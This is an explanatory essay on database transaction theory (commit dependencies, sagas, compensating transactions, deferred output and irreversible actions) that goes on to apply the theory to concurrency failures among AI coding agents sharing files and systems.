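*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains how a system can use this relation. The system lets the later operation run immediately and records the order in which the two transactions must commit if both do. If either aborts, the other can still commit. The paper calls this a commit dependency, but it is weaker than the kind used in Bamboo, where T2 must abort if T1 does.

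The system needs the order to keep the schedule serializable. Suppose T1 adds a name to waiting list A before T2 does, and T2 adds a name to waiting list B before T1 does. Running the transactions one after the other would put the same transaction's name first on both lists, so this result is wrong. The recorded rules require each transaction to commit before the other, which is impossible, so the system aborts one of them and the other can then commit. If the two had read each other's writes, both would have had to abort.

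### How the undo method limits concurrency

Whether two operations may overlap also depends on how the system undoes them. Weihl (1989), in *The Impact of Recovery on Concurrency Control*, compared two methods:

- **Update in place:** the system keeps one current state, which includes uncommitted changes. If a transaction aborts, the system reverses its operations.
- **Deferred update:** each transaction keeps its changes in a private list and sees only committed data and its own changes. The system applies the list when the transaction commits and discards it if the transaction aborts.

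Weihl's example is a bank account that can't go below zero, so a withdrawal either succeeds or is refused. Suppose the account holds $100, T1 has withdrawn $60 without committing, and T2 tries to withdraw $30. With update in place, T2 reads a balance of $40 and withdraws $30. Each withdrawal would also have succeeded without the other, so either transaction can abort safely. With deferred update, T2 reads a balance of $100, because T1's withdrawal is still in T1's private list. T2 could then withdraw $60 too, and applying both lists would leave the account at −$20. The system therefore has to make T2 wait.

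With a deposit, the reverse is true. Suppose the account holds $20, T1 has deposited $50 without committing, and T2 tries to withdraw $60. With update in place, T2 would read a balance of $70 and withdraw the money, and if T1 then aborted, the balance would be −$40. T2 therefore has to wait. With deferred update, T2 reads only the committed $20. It can withdraw $10 without relying on the deposit, so T1's abort would not affect it.

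The table applies Weihl's definitions to the main combinations.

| T1 has done this without committing | T2's operation | Update in place | Deferred update |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdrawal | successful withdrawal | can go ahead | must wait |
| deposit | successful withdrawal | must wait | can go ahead |
| withdrawal | refused withdrawal | must wait | can go ahead |
| deposit | refused withdrawal | can go ahead | must wait |
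| withdrawal | deposit | can go ahead | can go ahead |
| deposit or withdrawal | reading the balance | must wait | must wait |

The columns differ because T2's result is based on different information in each. With update in place, T2's result already reflects T1's operation, so the test is whether T2's operation would have had the same result if it had come first. With deferred update, neither result reflects the other operation, so the test is whether both operations can take effect, in either order, with the results they have already returned.

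Weihl proved that if the system delays every operation that fails the test for its undo method, all its schedules are correct, and that if it lets even one pair of operations that fails the test overlap, some schedule will go wrong. Designers therefore can't choose an undo method and a concurrency rule separately, although Weihl found that most earlier work on concurrency had done so by implicitly assuming update in place.

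Weihl's rules ignore the account's current balance, which makes them cautious. With update in place, a withdrawal of $10 must wait for an uncommitted deposit even if the account already held a million dollars. Weihl mentions a method by Patrick O'Neil that takes the current state into account. *Towards a Unified Theory of Concurrency Control and Recovery* (Schek, Weikum and Ye, 1993) later treated both problems in a single framework, which covers operations such as deposits and withdrawals as well as reads and writes.

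### Sagas

Under Weihl's rules, some transactions still have to wait for others to end, which is a problem if those others take days. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, and letting other transactions run in between. They called such a sequence a saga. Each step has a compensating transaction that offsets it, C1 for T1, C2 for T2 and so on. The system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps run:

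`T1 T2 ... Tn`

Or the saga stops after some step Tj, and the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order:

`T1 T2 ... Tj Cj ... C2 C1`

In Gray's travel agent example, T1 books a flight, T2 a hotel and T3 a car. If there is no car, T3 aborts like any other transaction and leaves nothing to offset. The system then runs C2, which cancels the hotel, and C1, which cancels the flight. It cancels in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight.

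Each step commits as soon as it is finished and releases its locks. Another customer who looks up the number of free seats after T1 is therefore reading committed data, and every step can be part of a strict schedule. But the seat is still provisional as far as the whole trip is concerned. If the whole trip were one transaction, the other customer's read would be dirty, and the schedule might be this one:

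`w1[x] r2[x] c2 a1`

A recoverable schedule does not let a writer abort after a transaction that read its changes has committed. In a saga this can happen, and the system leaves the reader alone and compensates for the writer's changes. Korth and colleagues explicitly accept unrecoverable schedules, provided that someone has defined the necessary compensation in advance.

A compensation also has to succeed, because there is no fallback if it fails. Korth and his colleagues therefore require the system to finish every compensation it starts, even after a crash, and never to abort one to break a deadlock. That is harder to ensure when the steps run on different companies' computers.

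Programmers rediscovered sagas almost three decades later, according to The Main Thread's newsletter article *The Saga Pattern*. They had begun to split applications into services that each had their own database, so no single commit could cover them all. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, recommends retrying a failed compensation and alerting a human operator if it keeps failing. Steps and compensations should also be safe to repeat, since the same message may arrive twice. A step can also take effect after its compensation, for example when the system refunds a payment that seemed to have failed and the charge then goes through.

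### When a compensation is sound

The guarantee of a saga covers its own steps but not the transactions that read from them. Korth and his colleagues defined what a compensation would have to achieve for those readers. They write CT for the transaction that compensates for T, and dep(T) for the transactions that read from T. Let X be a schedule of T, dep(T) and CT that starts from the database state S. X is sound if there is a schedule Y that contains only the transactions in dep(T) and satisfies

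`X(S) = Y(S)`

where X(S) is the state in which X leaves the database. In other words, the dependent transactions must end as if T had never run.

Y contains whatever the dependent programs would have done if they had started from S. Crossing out the operations of T and CT in X may not give Y, because the programs might have taken a different branch. The textbook's notation can't express this, so Korth and his colleagues included the programs in their model.

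In the earliest example of a cascading abort, T1 changes x from 1 to 2, and T2 reads x and sets y to 3. Suppose T2 commits and a compensation then sets x back to 1. If T2's program sets y to x + 1, it would have written 2 without T1, so the schedule is not sound. If the program always sets y to 3, the schedule is sound.

Soundness is guaranteed if every operation of the dependent transactions commutes with every operation of the compensation. Korth and his colleagues illustrate this with two items, a and b. Suppose they start at 10 and 3:

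1. T adds 2 to a, which becomes 12.
2. A dependent transaction reads b and adds it to a, which becomes 15.
3. CT subtracts 2 from a, which becomes 13.

Without T and its compensation CT, a would also have gone from 10 to 13. Since the operations commute, CT could have run immediately after T without changing the result. There it would have cancelled T exactly, because in this model a compensation must simply undo its transaction when nothing runs between them.

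A transaction that copies the value of a into one of its own variables doesn't meet this condition, since the copy would be different after the subtraction. The earlier transaction that read the total is an example. Under the rules for commuting operations it had to abort, but after a compensation it keeps its outdated figure.

### An order refused for lack of stock

Suppose a shop has 10 units of a product. A customer orders 8, which leaves 2. A second customer orders 5, and the program refuses because too few are left. The first customer then cancels, and the compensation adds 8 back to the stock.

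The shop now has 10 units and has refused the second order. Without the first order, it would have accepted that order and had 5 units left. So the schedule is not sound, even though the stock figure is correct.

Knowing what the operations do doesn't solve the problem. With update in place, a refusal that follows an uncommitted withdrawal has to wait. With deferred update, the second order would find 10 units and succeed, but a successful withdrawal has to wait for an earlier uncommitted one. Either way, the second customer gets no answer until the first order is final.

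| Method | Answer to the second order while the first is open | After the first customer withdraws | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict locking or Weihl's rules | none | the shop accepts the order | 5 |
| Commit dependency | a provisional refusal | the system aborts the second order and runs it again, and the shop accepts it | 5 |
| Compensation | a final refusal | the refusal stands | 10 |
| Compensation with a waiting list | a place on the list | the shop fills the order from the list | 5 |

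Korth and his colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a flight has 100 seats and 95 reservations. One transaction reserves the last 5 seats. Another requests 3 and is refused, which raises the count of rejected requests from 10 to 11. The first transaction then cancels. The flight ends up with 95 reservations and 11 rejections, but without the first transaction it would have had 98 and 10. They consider this result unsound but acceptable.

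To allow for such cases, they define weaker forms of soundness, in which the final state may differ from Y(S) if the two are related in a specified way. For example, if Y would have kept reservations within the number of seats, X must do so too. The flight example meets this standard, and the shop example meets the equivalent one, that stock must never be negative.

Korth and his colleagues also mention the waiting list in the table's last row. When a passenger cancels, the compensation can reverse the booking and also move someone from the waiting list to the confirmed list. Another remedy is a semantic lock, arc42's term for a marker showing that a record belongs to an unfinished saga. The shop could mark the 8 units as pending and tell the second customer that they may become available.

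Withdrawing a delivery can cause more trouble than withdrawing an order. Suppose the shop has 10 units and records a delivery of 20 more. It sells 25, which leaves 5, and then finds that the delivery never arrived. Subtracting 20 would leave −15. Korth and his colleagues require a compensation to preserve any condition that held before T and that the dependent transactions were meant to maintain. Plain subtraction isn't a valid compensation because it breaks the condition that stock is never negative. The shop has to find 15 units elsewhere or cancel a sale, and a database can't choose between these by itself.

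### What compensation leaves in place

Compensation can't reverse the decisions that others made in the meantime. The second customer may have bought the product elsewhere, and putting 8 units back in stock doesn't recover that sale.

Even within the database, some effects remain. Korth and his colleagues give a general-purpose compensation that treats each item according to who changed it:

| Who changed the item | What the compensation does |
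|---|---|
| only T | restores the original value |
| only dependent transactions | keeps the current value |
| both | keeps the dependent transactions' changes without T's |

In the example with x and y, this method restores x to 1 and leaves y at 3, because only T2 changed y. It removes T's changes but not their effect on what other transactions wrote elsewhere.

How much to reverse can also be a matter of policy. When a customer returns goods, a shop may give a refund or store credit. The sale may also have led the shop to reorder from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list, and someone has to decide in advance whether the compensation should reverse these too. Korth and his colleagues leave out actions such as dispensing cash or firing a missile, which nobody can reverse by changing a database. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of work on compensation,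 notes many competing formal approaches and no standard theory.

The case for compensation is that the alternative works badly for long activities. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas because long transactions held on to data and seriously delayed short ones. Korth and his colleagues add that people who design something together need access to each other's unfinished work, which strict schedules forbid. If the first customer takes a week to decide, a lock on the stock record blocks every other order for that product for a week. With compensation, the shop can answer every order immediately, but it may refuse some that it could have filled.

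How often that happens depends on how scarce the product is. If the shop has 1,000 units, an open order for 8 hardly ever causes a refusal. If no one is refused, withdrawing the order leaves the same stock as if the customer had never placed it. If the shop has only 10 units, an unnecessary refusal is likely, and it may be worth making the second customer wait or keeping a waiting list.

Korth and his colleagues acknowledge that many practical transactions fail even the conditions for the weaker forms of soundness, and they advise making those transactions wait rather than exposing uncommitted data to them. If the shop's only requirement is that stock never goes negative, it can let new orders use a stock figure that already subtracts other customers' open orders, because withdrawing an order only adds stock. But it should not let new orders draw on an unconfirmed delivery.

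## Readers the system cannot abort

A shop's database can stop its own transactions from drawing on an unconfirmed delivery, but it can't stop a clerk who has seen the new stock figure from acting on it. Suppose the shop has 10 units. T1 records a delivery of 20 more and displays the new total, 30, before it commits. The clerk reads the screen, opens another program and promises a customer 25 units, which T2 records as item y. T2 commits, and T1 then aborts because the delivery never arrived. The system has executed this schedule:

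`r1[x] w1[x,30] w2[y,25] c2 a1`

T2 depended on T1, since the clerk would not have promised 25 units from a stock of 10. But T2 never read x, so by the textbook's definition it did not read from T1. The schedule therefore counts as recoverable, cascadeless and even strict, although the shop has promised 15 units it doesn't have. If T2 had read x, the schedule would not even have been recoverable.

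All these definitions depend on the textbook's assumption that transactions influence each other only through the database. The textbook uses a case like the clerk's to show what goes wrong when that assumption fails. The system has no record of the link between T1 and T2, so it cannot delay T2's commit or abort T2 when T1 aborts.

Cheriton and Skeen described a similar gap in networks that deliver messages to all participants in a consistent order. They argued that a group of computers almost always has "hidden channels", ways of communicating that the network doesn't capture, such as a shared database (summarised in MIT CSAIL, 2013). The clerk is a hidden channel for the shop's database, and an AI agent that reads files through ordinary commands can be another.

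### Withholding output until the commit

The textbook blames the user, "in a sense", because the clerk trusted T1's output before T1 committed and so carried T1's effects into T2.

The textbook also offers a remedy that doesn't rely on people being careful, in which the system holds back a transaction's output until the transaction has committed. The clerk would then see the figure of 30 only if it was final. This gives people the same protection that a cascadeless schedule gives transactions.

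A system can withhold output only if it controls the channel that carries it. System R, an early IBM research database, lacked that control. Its programs wrote to terminals through the operating system's standard interface, and the database could not recover those messages. A user could therefore see a result that the system later undid, or never see the confirmation of a transaction that had committed just before a crash. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray et al., 1981) calls this "a major design error" and concludes that a database must log output messages and coordinate their delivery with the commit, as commercial systems already did.

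*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) applied deferred output to a whole computer. Its file system for Linux, xsyncfs, lets a program continue before its changes have reached the disk, but gives the program a commit dependency on those changes. The operating system holds back anything the program sends to the screen or the network until the changes are on the disk. If the program passes data to another program on the same computer, the second program inherits the dependency. Before a program does something whose effects the operating system can't track, it has to wait until the changes it depends on are stored.

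On tests with heavy disk use, xsyncfs came within 7% of the speed of a standard file system that doesn't hold back output. Users rarely notice the delay, because the system starts a commit as soon as output is waiting, and a commit usually takes less time than a person can perceive. The system can commit changes at any time because only a failure, such as a crash or a power cut, can undo them. A transaction that has hours of work left or needs somebody's approval cannot commit on demand, so withholding its output would keep people waiting for hours.

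### When the transaction needs an answer

Deferred output works well if a transaction collects all its input before it produces any output. It fails if the transaction has to show something and then wait for a reply. Suppose T1 finds two flights and asks a traveller to choose:

1. 09:00, $180
2. 14:00, $120

The traveller has to see the list to choose, and T1 can't commit until the traveller has chosen, so the system has to display the list before T1 commits.

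Suppose the traveller types 2, and the system then aborts T1 to break a deadlock. It could run T1 again with the saved answer, but other transactions may have changed the data. If the 09:00 flight has sold out and a 20:00 flight has become available, the 20:00 flight is now second on the list, and the saved answer would book it instead of the 14:00. Saving "the 14:00 flight" instead of the number 2 would avoid that mistake, but the price may have risen or a better flight may have appeared. The textbook therefore concludes that the system can't reuse the old answer and has to ask again.

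Systems that recover from crashes often reuse saved input. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes methods for programs that exchange messages with each other and with the outside world. A common approach is to save each input before the program processes it, because the outside world may not be able to supply it again. Some methods also record every other unpredictable event and replay them all in the original order. This returns the program to its state before the crash, so the saved answer still fits the question.

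A database that reruns an aborted transaction doesn't recreate what the transaction read the first time. It could perhaps reuse the traveller's answer if the second list matched the first, but the traveller's plans may have changed by then.

Another solution is to split the work into two transactions, as in the earlier contractor example, and let the traveller decide between them. The traveller then risks a stale read instead of a dirty one. Splitting the work is harder if the first transaction has to change something, such as reserving a seat on each flight, because the system needs a compensation in case the traveller chooses neither.

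### Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions change the world directly, unlike a figure on a screen, which a person can ignore. In 1981, Gray divided a transaction's actions into three groups. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database writes, are ones the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts. Real actions, such as paying out cash from a dispenser or moving an aeroplane's wings, are ones nobody can undo. Gray had already observed in *A Transaction Model* (1980) that the system cannot control a $100 bill once a transaction has given it away, and that there is no undo for eating a cake.

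Gray's solution was to make real actions wait for the commit:

1. When the program requests a real action, the system adds it to a list instead of performing it.
2. If the transaction aborts, the system discards the list.
3. If the transaction commits, the system first saves the list on storage that survives a crash.
4. The system then performs the actions and marks each one as done.

Some systems for AI agents hold back e-mails and payments in a similar way.

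A system can crash after performing an action, such as paying out cash, but before recording it as done. When it restarts, it can't tell whether the action was performed. Gray therefore required that repeating a real action have no further effect. One way to achieve this is to number the messages so that the receiver can discard duplicates. A cash dispenser can do this if it records the numbers of past payments, but a printer that keeps no such record may print the same letter twice.

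In Gray's model, a transaction consists of a prelude, which the system can undo and retry, and a commitment, which starts with the first action that has no undo. Deferring real actions makes the prelude as long as possible. Users notice the retries only if the transaction sent them messages during an attempt that the system later undid, which is the same problem as the clerk's.

Elnozahy and colleagues describe a less demanding rule for systems that only have to recover from failures. Before sending output, such a system must make sure it can restore the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. It can therefore send output halfway through a long job. A database transaction has to wait until the end because its program or user may still cancel it, even if nothing fails.

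Deferral also fails when a transaction needs the result of a real action. The travel agent in Gray's example can't wait until the whole trip is final to contact the hotel, because the trip depends on whether the hotel has a room. The booking has to be a separate transaction with its own compensating transaction, like a step in a saga.

Gray proposed that each such step return the name and details of its compensation, and that the system log them. If no program could carry out the compensation, it might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray admitted that this might not seem very satisfying, but said it was better than the entirely manual process in use at the time, because the system would at least keep track of what had been done and what still had to be undone.

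### Three kinds of reader

After an abort, a system's options depend on whether it has a record of who read the uncommitted value and whether it can undo what that reader did. The table shows the options for three kinds of reader.

| | Running transaction | Recorded recipient | Unrecorded reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | a transaction that read the stock figure | a customer who received the figure by e-mail | a colleague who heard the figure from the clerk |
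| Does the system have a record of the read? | yes | yes | no |
| Can the system undo the reader's work? | yes | no | no |
| Abort the reader | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Notify the reader | unnecessary | possible | only through a general announcement |
| Withhold the value until commit | possible | possible | possible |
| Label the value as provisional | possible | possible | possible |

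Recorded recipients also include other companies' systems and transactions that have already committed, such as those that read from an unfinished saga.

To abort a reader, the system needs a complete record of what the reader read and must have delayed its commit. Notifying a person requires a record of what they received and a way to reach them. The person then has to work out what they did because of the value and whom they told, much as the system searches for dependent transactions. Unlike a database, a person may know that they ignored the value and that nothing needs correcting.

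*Undo for Operators* describes an e-mail store, built by Brown and Patterson, that accounts for some of what users saw before an operator repaired a fault. After the repair, the system replays the users' logged actions, tracks any inconsistencies that have become visible to them, and compensates for these. For example, if a repair removes an infected message that someone has already read, a mail system can leave a note in its place explaining why the message is gone.

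Withholding a value works even if the system can't identify who would have read it. But the system must control every channel to the value, readers must be able to wait, and the transaction must be able to finish without their answers. Labeling the value as provisional works only if readers notice the label and later find out whether the change became final. If the system doesn't record who reads a value, it has to take precautions before the read, because it can't identify whom to contact afterwards.

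A system can sometimes turn an unrecorded reader into a recorded one. If the clerk's screen showed T1's transaction number and the clerk entered it with the promise to the customer, the database could make T2's commit wait for T1's. This works only if the clerk enters the number every time. *Extended Transaction Models for Software Development Environments* (1988) goes further and proposes a model that makes certain users part of the system. They can take part in transactions and in the interactions among them, while everyone else sees the transactions as if they had run one after another.

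A log of who opened each record is easier to introduce but less exact. It includes people who opened the record and ignored the figure, and it misses people who heard the figure from someone else.

### Is it enough to label output as a draft?

If the clerk's screen had shown "30 (draft)", the textbook's case against the user would be stronger, because the clerk would have chosen to rely on a figure marked as not final.

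Labelling a change as unconfirmed is also more useful than withholding it when people can adapt to it. A calendar that shows unconfirmed room bookings in grey lets colleagues plan around them. Readers usually know better than the system how much work they would lose if the change were withdrawn. But they can't tell from the word "draft" how likely a withdrawal is or how long the decision will take.

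A label's main weakness is that it doesn't stay with the information. The clerk types 25 into another program, which stores it as an ordinary number. Once T2 commits, later transactions treat that number as final. Readers also have to remember to check what became of the draft. Someone who cites a document by a provisional reference number, for example, has to check later whether the number has changed.

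A label is an even weaker defence when the system prompts the reader for a response. The traveller had to rely on the uncommitted list to choose a flight, so it makes little sense to say they should have waited.

A label can shift the blame for a mistake, but it doesn't correct the data. Even if the clerk ignored a clear warning, the shop has promised 25 units, and an aborted transaction is supposed to leave no effects. A label is a reasonable substitute for withholding the data if readers are free to wait and can easily find out the outcome, for example through a link to the transaction's status. If the system needed someone's answer before it could commit, it should also notify that person when the transaction aborts.

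## How far agents' work fits the transaction model

An AI agent may spend an afternoon reading files in a shared code base, changing some, running tests and changing more. A database program would mark the start of such work and end it with a commit or an abort. Agents' tools usually mark neither the start nor the end, so anyone applying the theory to agents must first decide what counts as the transaction, its reads, its writes and its commit.

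### The terms one by one

An agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as opening a file, and the program around it, called the harness, carries the action out. The harness then adds the result to the agent's context, the text the model uses to choose its next action.

| Term | In a database | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | the operations that end in one commit or abort | a whole task, a part of it or a single action |
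| Read | a request for an item's value | anything that enters the context |
| Write | a new value for an item | any change outside the context that others can read |
| Commit | a request from the program, which the system confirms | a merge or an approval, and often nothing |

The size of a transaction is a choice. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the options. Small transactions leave less time for conflicts, while large ones, such as adding a whole feature, need less coordination but are harder to undo. Agents could mark the boundaries with explicit commands, but this assumes that language models reason reliably about transactions. If the system infers the boundaries instead, it may split work that belongs together.

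An agent's reads include files, search results, the output of commands, messages from other agents and its own instructions. The textbook assumption is that a transaction may have used everything it read. This assumption suits agents because it is hard to tell from outside which part of the context led to a particular change.

Some of these reads are of things a database would not count as data. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) describes an agent that collects evidence about a supplier under one policy, then pauses for a person's approval. During the pause, operators publish a stricter policy, rebuild the search index and change what a risk score means. The agent resumes and combines its saved findings with results produced under the new rules. Every call succeeds, but the resulting report has no consistent basis. Mozafari also examined the 100 most popular public code bases that use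 LangGraph, a framework for long-running agents. Of the 54 that could pause and resume work, four (7.4%) allowed such a mixture, though the audit did not establish whether one had ever occurred.

Who can see a write depends on where the change is made. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released in October 2026, ahead of its journal volume) distinguishes three places: the agent's own context and local files, the records of the program that hands out tasks, and external systems such as code repositories and web services. It calls everything a task reads and writes in these places the task's footprint. Only the agent can see its context, while a change to an external system may be visible to everyone immediately.

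Commit is the hardest part of the transaction model to identify in an agent's work. When an agent reports that it has finished, usually nothing changes, because others could already read its files and no system guarantees that the files will be kept. If anyone guarantees that, it is the person who approves, merges or releases the work.

### A proposed definition

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, define an agentic transaction as a finite sequence of steps that an agent takes to accomplish a task:

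`τ = ⟨r1, ..., rn⟩`, where `ri = (ci, ai, fi)`

In each step, `ci` is the agent's context, `ai` its action and `fi` the feedback from its environment. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves rules such as the code still passing its tests. Otherwise, the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them, so that no invalid effects remain.

The definition handles reads well, because every step includes the full context. To test the rest, suppose an agent (T1) changes a shared file, a colleague (T2) uses it in a product release, and the agent's task then fails its conditions:

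`w1[x] r2[x] c2 a1`

The system restores the file, which is all the definition requires. But the release still depends on the change, so the schedule is not recoverable. The definition covers one transaction at a time and doesn't restrict which others may read its effects or when they may commit.

Sun and colleagues state the missing condition separately, under atomicity: a transaction's effects should become visible only after all its required operations and checks have succeeded. This would make schedules cascadeless, but only for effects that the system can withhold. For example, it can't withhold an e-mail if the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

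They also use the term for two different units: the whole task, and each cycle of exploring, executing and validating within it. In their system, later cycles can use a cycle's results as soon as that cycle passes validation. If each cycle commits separately, the whole task is a saga, and a failure in the fifth cycle may mean undoing work that committed in the second.

The definition also doesn't settle whether the task's conditions include a person's approval. If they do, the transaction stays open until someone reviews it, perhaps for days. Otherwise, a reviewer can reject work that has already committed.

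### When every step commits at once

Many agents change files, records and servers in place. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to a live system, such as a group of servers, takes effect the moment the agent makes it. Often the agent has no private copy in which to try the change first. If the agent also declares no commit, nobody else can tell its finished changes from its unfinished ones. People and programs use each change as soon as it appears, so in effect every step commits immediately.

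Suppose an agent changes a configuration file, x. A colleague builds and ships a release from it. An hour later, a reviewer rejects the agent's task and restores the file. There are two ways to describe this.

If each step is a transaction, the agent's change commits immediately, and the reviewer's restoration is a third transaction, T3:

`w1[x] c1 r2[x] c2 w3[x] c3`

This schedule is strict because the colleague read a committed value. T3 is a compensating transaction that leaves the release as it is. But the reviewer revoked a change after it had committed. If that can happen to any change, a commit only means that others can read the change, and nobody can rely on it as final.

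If the whole task is one transaction, which ends with the reviewer's decision, the schedule is the one used to test the definition:

`w1[x] r2[x] c2 a1`

The colleague read the agent's uncommitted setting, which is a dirty read, and committed before the agent's task ended. The schedule is therefore unrecoverable. Once the setting is rejected, someone must either leave in place a release based on it or withdraw that release after it has shipped.

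The facts and the harm are the same in both descriptions. Calling each step committed makes the schedule formally correct but doesn't make the release any safer. The second description is more useful to a team that can still reject the whole task, because it shows that the colleague's read is a risk.

A schedule can still be recoverable after a late rollback. If the colleague is still building the release, they can stop and start again, provided someone tells them.

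An agent that commits at every step resembles a saga, but it usually has no compensations prepared in advance. After 200 commands, it may have recorded what it did but not how to reverse it.

### When the agent works on a branch

In version control systems such as Git, an agent can work on a branch, a separate line of changes that starts from a copy of the shared code. Others keep using the main version until someone merges the branch into it. The merge is the transaction's commit, and discarding the branch is an abort that affects nobody else. This is deferred update, one of the two methods that Weihl compared. Reversing a merge takes a new change, as with any committed transaction.

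The protection lasts only as long as nobody else uses the branch. A colleague who starts a second branch from the agent's unmerged one has made a dirty read and should not merge the second branch before the agent's. Git records where the second branch started, so the team can find the dependency. Mraz and colleagues add that a local copy of the code hides changes from the shared repository, but not from other agents in the same copy.

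A clean merge doesn't guarantee a correct result, because Git compares lines of text. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent finds no uses of a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a use of it in a different file. The two changes merge without a conflict, but the code now uses a definition that no longer exists. Snapshot isolation allows the same kind of error.

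A branch also holds only files. If the agent changes a customer database or restarts a server as part of the same task, each of those actions takes effect and commits immediately, while the code commits only at the merge.

### Dirty reads, stale reads and lost updates

Branches and delayed commits deal with dirty reads, but most documented agent failures are of two other kinds. The table shows the difference for two agents, T1 and T2.

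| Failure | Schedule | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty read | `w1[x] r2[x] a1` | T2 uses a value that the system later undoes | delay the read, or delay T2's commit and abort T2 if T1 aborts |
| Stale read | `r2[x] w1[x] c1 w2[y] c2` | T2 uses a value that T1 has since replaced | before T2 commits, check that x has not changed |
| Lost update | `r1[x] r2[x] w1[x] c1 w2[x] c2` | T2 overwrites T1's change with a version based on the old x | lock x, or reject T2's write |

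Agents are especially prone to the last two because they spend so long thinking. Yang and colleagues note that a model may reason for seconds or minutes between actions that take milliseconds, and other agents can change the same files several times during that time.

They give four main examples:

- One agent reads a configuration file and writes a program that connects to the addresses listed there. Meanwhile, another agent changes the addresses.
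- Two agents read the same file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and whichever saves last erases the other's work.
- One agent announces a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third has already started on the original plan.
- In a game such as Minecraft, an agent acts on a message about the state of the world after another agent has changed that state.

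Nothing aborts in any of these cases. If each change commits as soon as an agent makes it, all four can occur in strict schedules, so the rules against cascading aborts would not prevent them.

Yang and colleagues argue that such failures violate isolation, which they define as equivalence to some serial order. They are right about the lost update, since the second agent would have kept the first one's work if it had started after the first had finished. But the configuration file schedule, as they describe it, is serializable, because the program would have been just as outdated if the first agent had finished it before the second changed the addresses. The problem there is that nobody was responsible for updating the program. A check at commit would still help, because it would make the first agent repeat its work with the new addresses.

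Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a running system that was not serializable. Agent A had to find every service with a faulty software image, a packaged copy of the program, and repair it. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, called geo, using whatever image geo had at the time. The main steps were:

1. A listed the services and found three with the faulty image, including geo.
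2. B read geo's image, which was still the faulty one.
3. B created the trial copy with that image.
4. A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty image and was due to receive real users at the next release. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image, and in the opposite order A would have found the trial copy and repaired it. Neither agent read a value that anyone later undid. They also never wrote to the same item, so dividing the writes between them would not have helped.

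The measurements in *Position* all come from other studies, and the link to concurrency is often the paper's own interpretation. For example, one study found "inter-agent misalignment" in 36.9% of failures. *Position* attributes this category to stale reads and inconsistent state, but it covers other problems too. The most direct evidence the paper cites is a comparison in which coding agents scored 63.3% when each had its own copy of the files and 55.5% when they shared one. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents without separating them made the results slightly worse. Yang and colleagues leave more rigorous testing to future work.

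In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) measured stale reads directly, using a server of the same name that stores shared notes for several agents. The server logs which version of each note an agent has fetched. When the agent submits a change, the server rejects it if any of the other notes in the log have changed since the agent fetched them. In one experiment, four agents designed a data-processing system. Each was responsible for one part and read all four. With the check turned off, 590 of 639 changes relied on at least one outdated note.

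Khan cautions that this 92% rate largely reflects the set-up, in which all four agents wrote at the same time, and the experiment didn't measure whether the designs were worse. In a separate experiment with 600 trials, the agents' combined work was coherent every time, whether or not their information was up to date. The harm from stale reads seems to depend heavily on the task.

Preventing lost updates does not always keep shared work consistent. When several agents wrote to a single shared note, the note contradicted itself in 85.6% of trials if later writes could erase earlier ones. It did so in every trial if S-Bus preserved all contributions, because its check did not require the agents to agree.

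### Four coding tasks in four orders

Mraz and colleagues tested what happens when agents run in parallel without a record of what they read and write. A planner agent divided a coding task into subtasks for worker agents to carry out, and it could not revise its plan along the way. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took turns in these roles. Each result is an average of five runs.

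They compared four ways of ordering the subtasks:

- **Sequential:** one at a time.
- **Uncoordinated:** as many as possible in parallel, with looser rules about what has to come first.
- **Task-ordered:** in parallel, but in the order the plan requires.
- **Conflict-ordered:** as in task-ordered, and if one subtask writes something that another reads or writes, those two also run in a fixed order.

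One of the errors they counted was premature consumption, a dirty read in which an agent reads another's output before that subtask is complete. They also counted cases in which an agent relied on something another had changed, which they compare to stale reads, or overwrote another's work. The first two errors became more common as more subtasks ran in parallel.

| Task | What the agents had to work with | Result |
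|---|---|---|
| 1. Pattern-matching bug | the cause and a list of files to fix | succeeded even when uncoordinated, up to 2.4 times as fast and about 26% cheaper |
| 2. Mathematical error | only the symptoms | every planner produced a faulty plan, whatever the order |
| 3. Fault in merging media files | the symptoms and cause, but agents had to communicate during the work | every planner produced a faulty plan, whatever the order |
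| 4. Removal of an outdated option | a plan written by a person | depended on the order |

The first three tasks show the limits of coordination. In Task 1, the instructions already contained the important dependencies, and later agents fixed earlier mistakes. In Tasks 2 and 3, no ordering could make up for a bad plan. Opus wrote more robust plans than Haiku, with fewer subtasks and fewer errors. When Haiku planned, the error rates were about the same whichever model carried out the plan.

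Task 4 used the Django web framework. One agent removed an option from a central component, and three others then updated the code that used it. Under the plan, these three would change different files, but two edited the same test file. After the merge, one agent's test set-up no longer ran, yet the tests still passed. The first agent had also deleted a stored value that another agent's debugging code still needed, and nobody noticed until the final tests failed. That other agent had started after the first agent finished, so this was not a dirty read. The plan had the subtasks in the right order but did not record that one of them needed the deleted value.

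Running the subtasks one at a time worked. The task-ordered version took about 40% less time, but it produced faulty code and used no fewer tokens, the units of text that determine the price. The researchers then returned the failed plan to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies and wrote a conflict-ordered plan. This plan succeeded with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version at a similar token cost.

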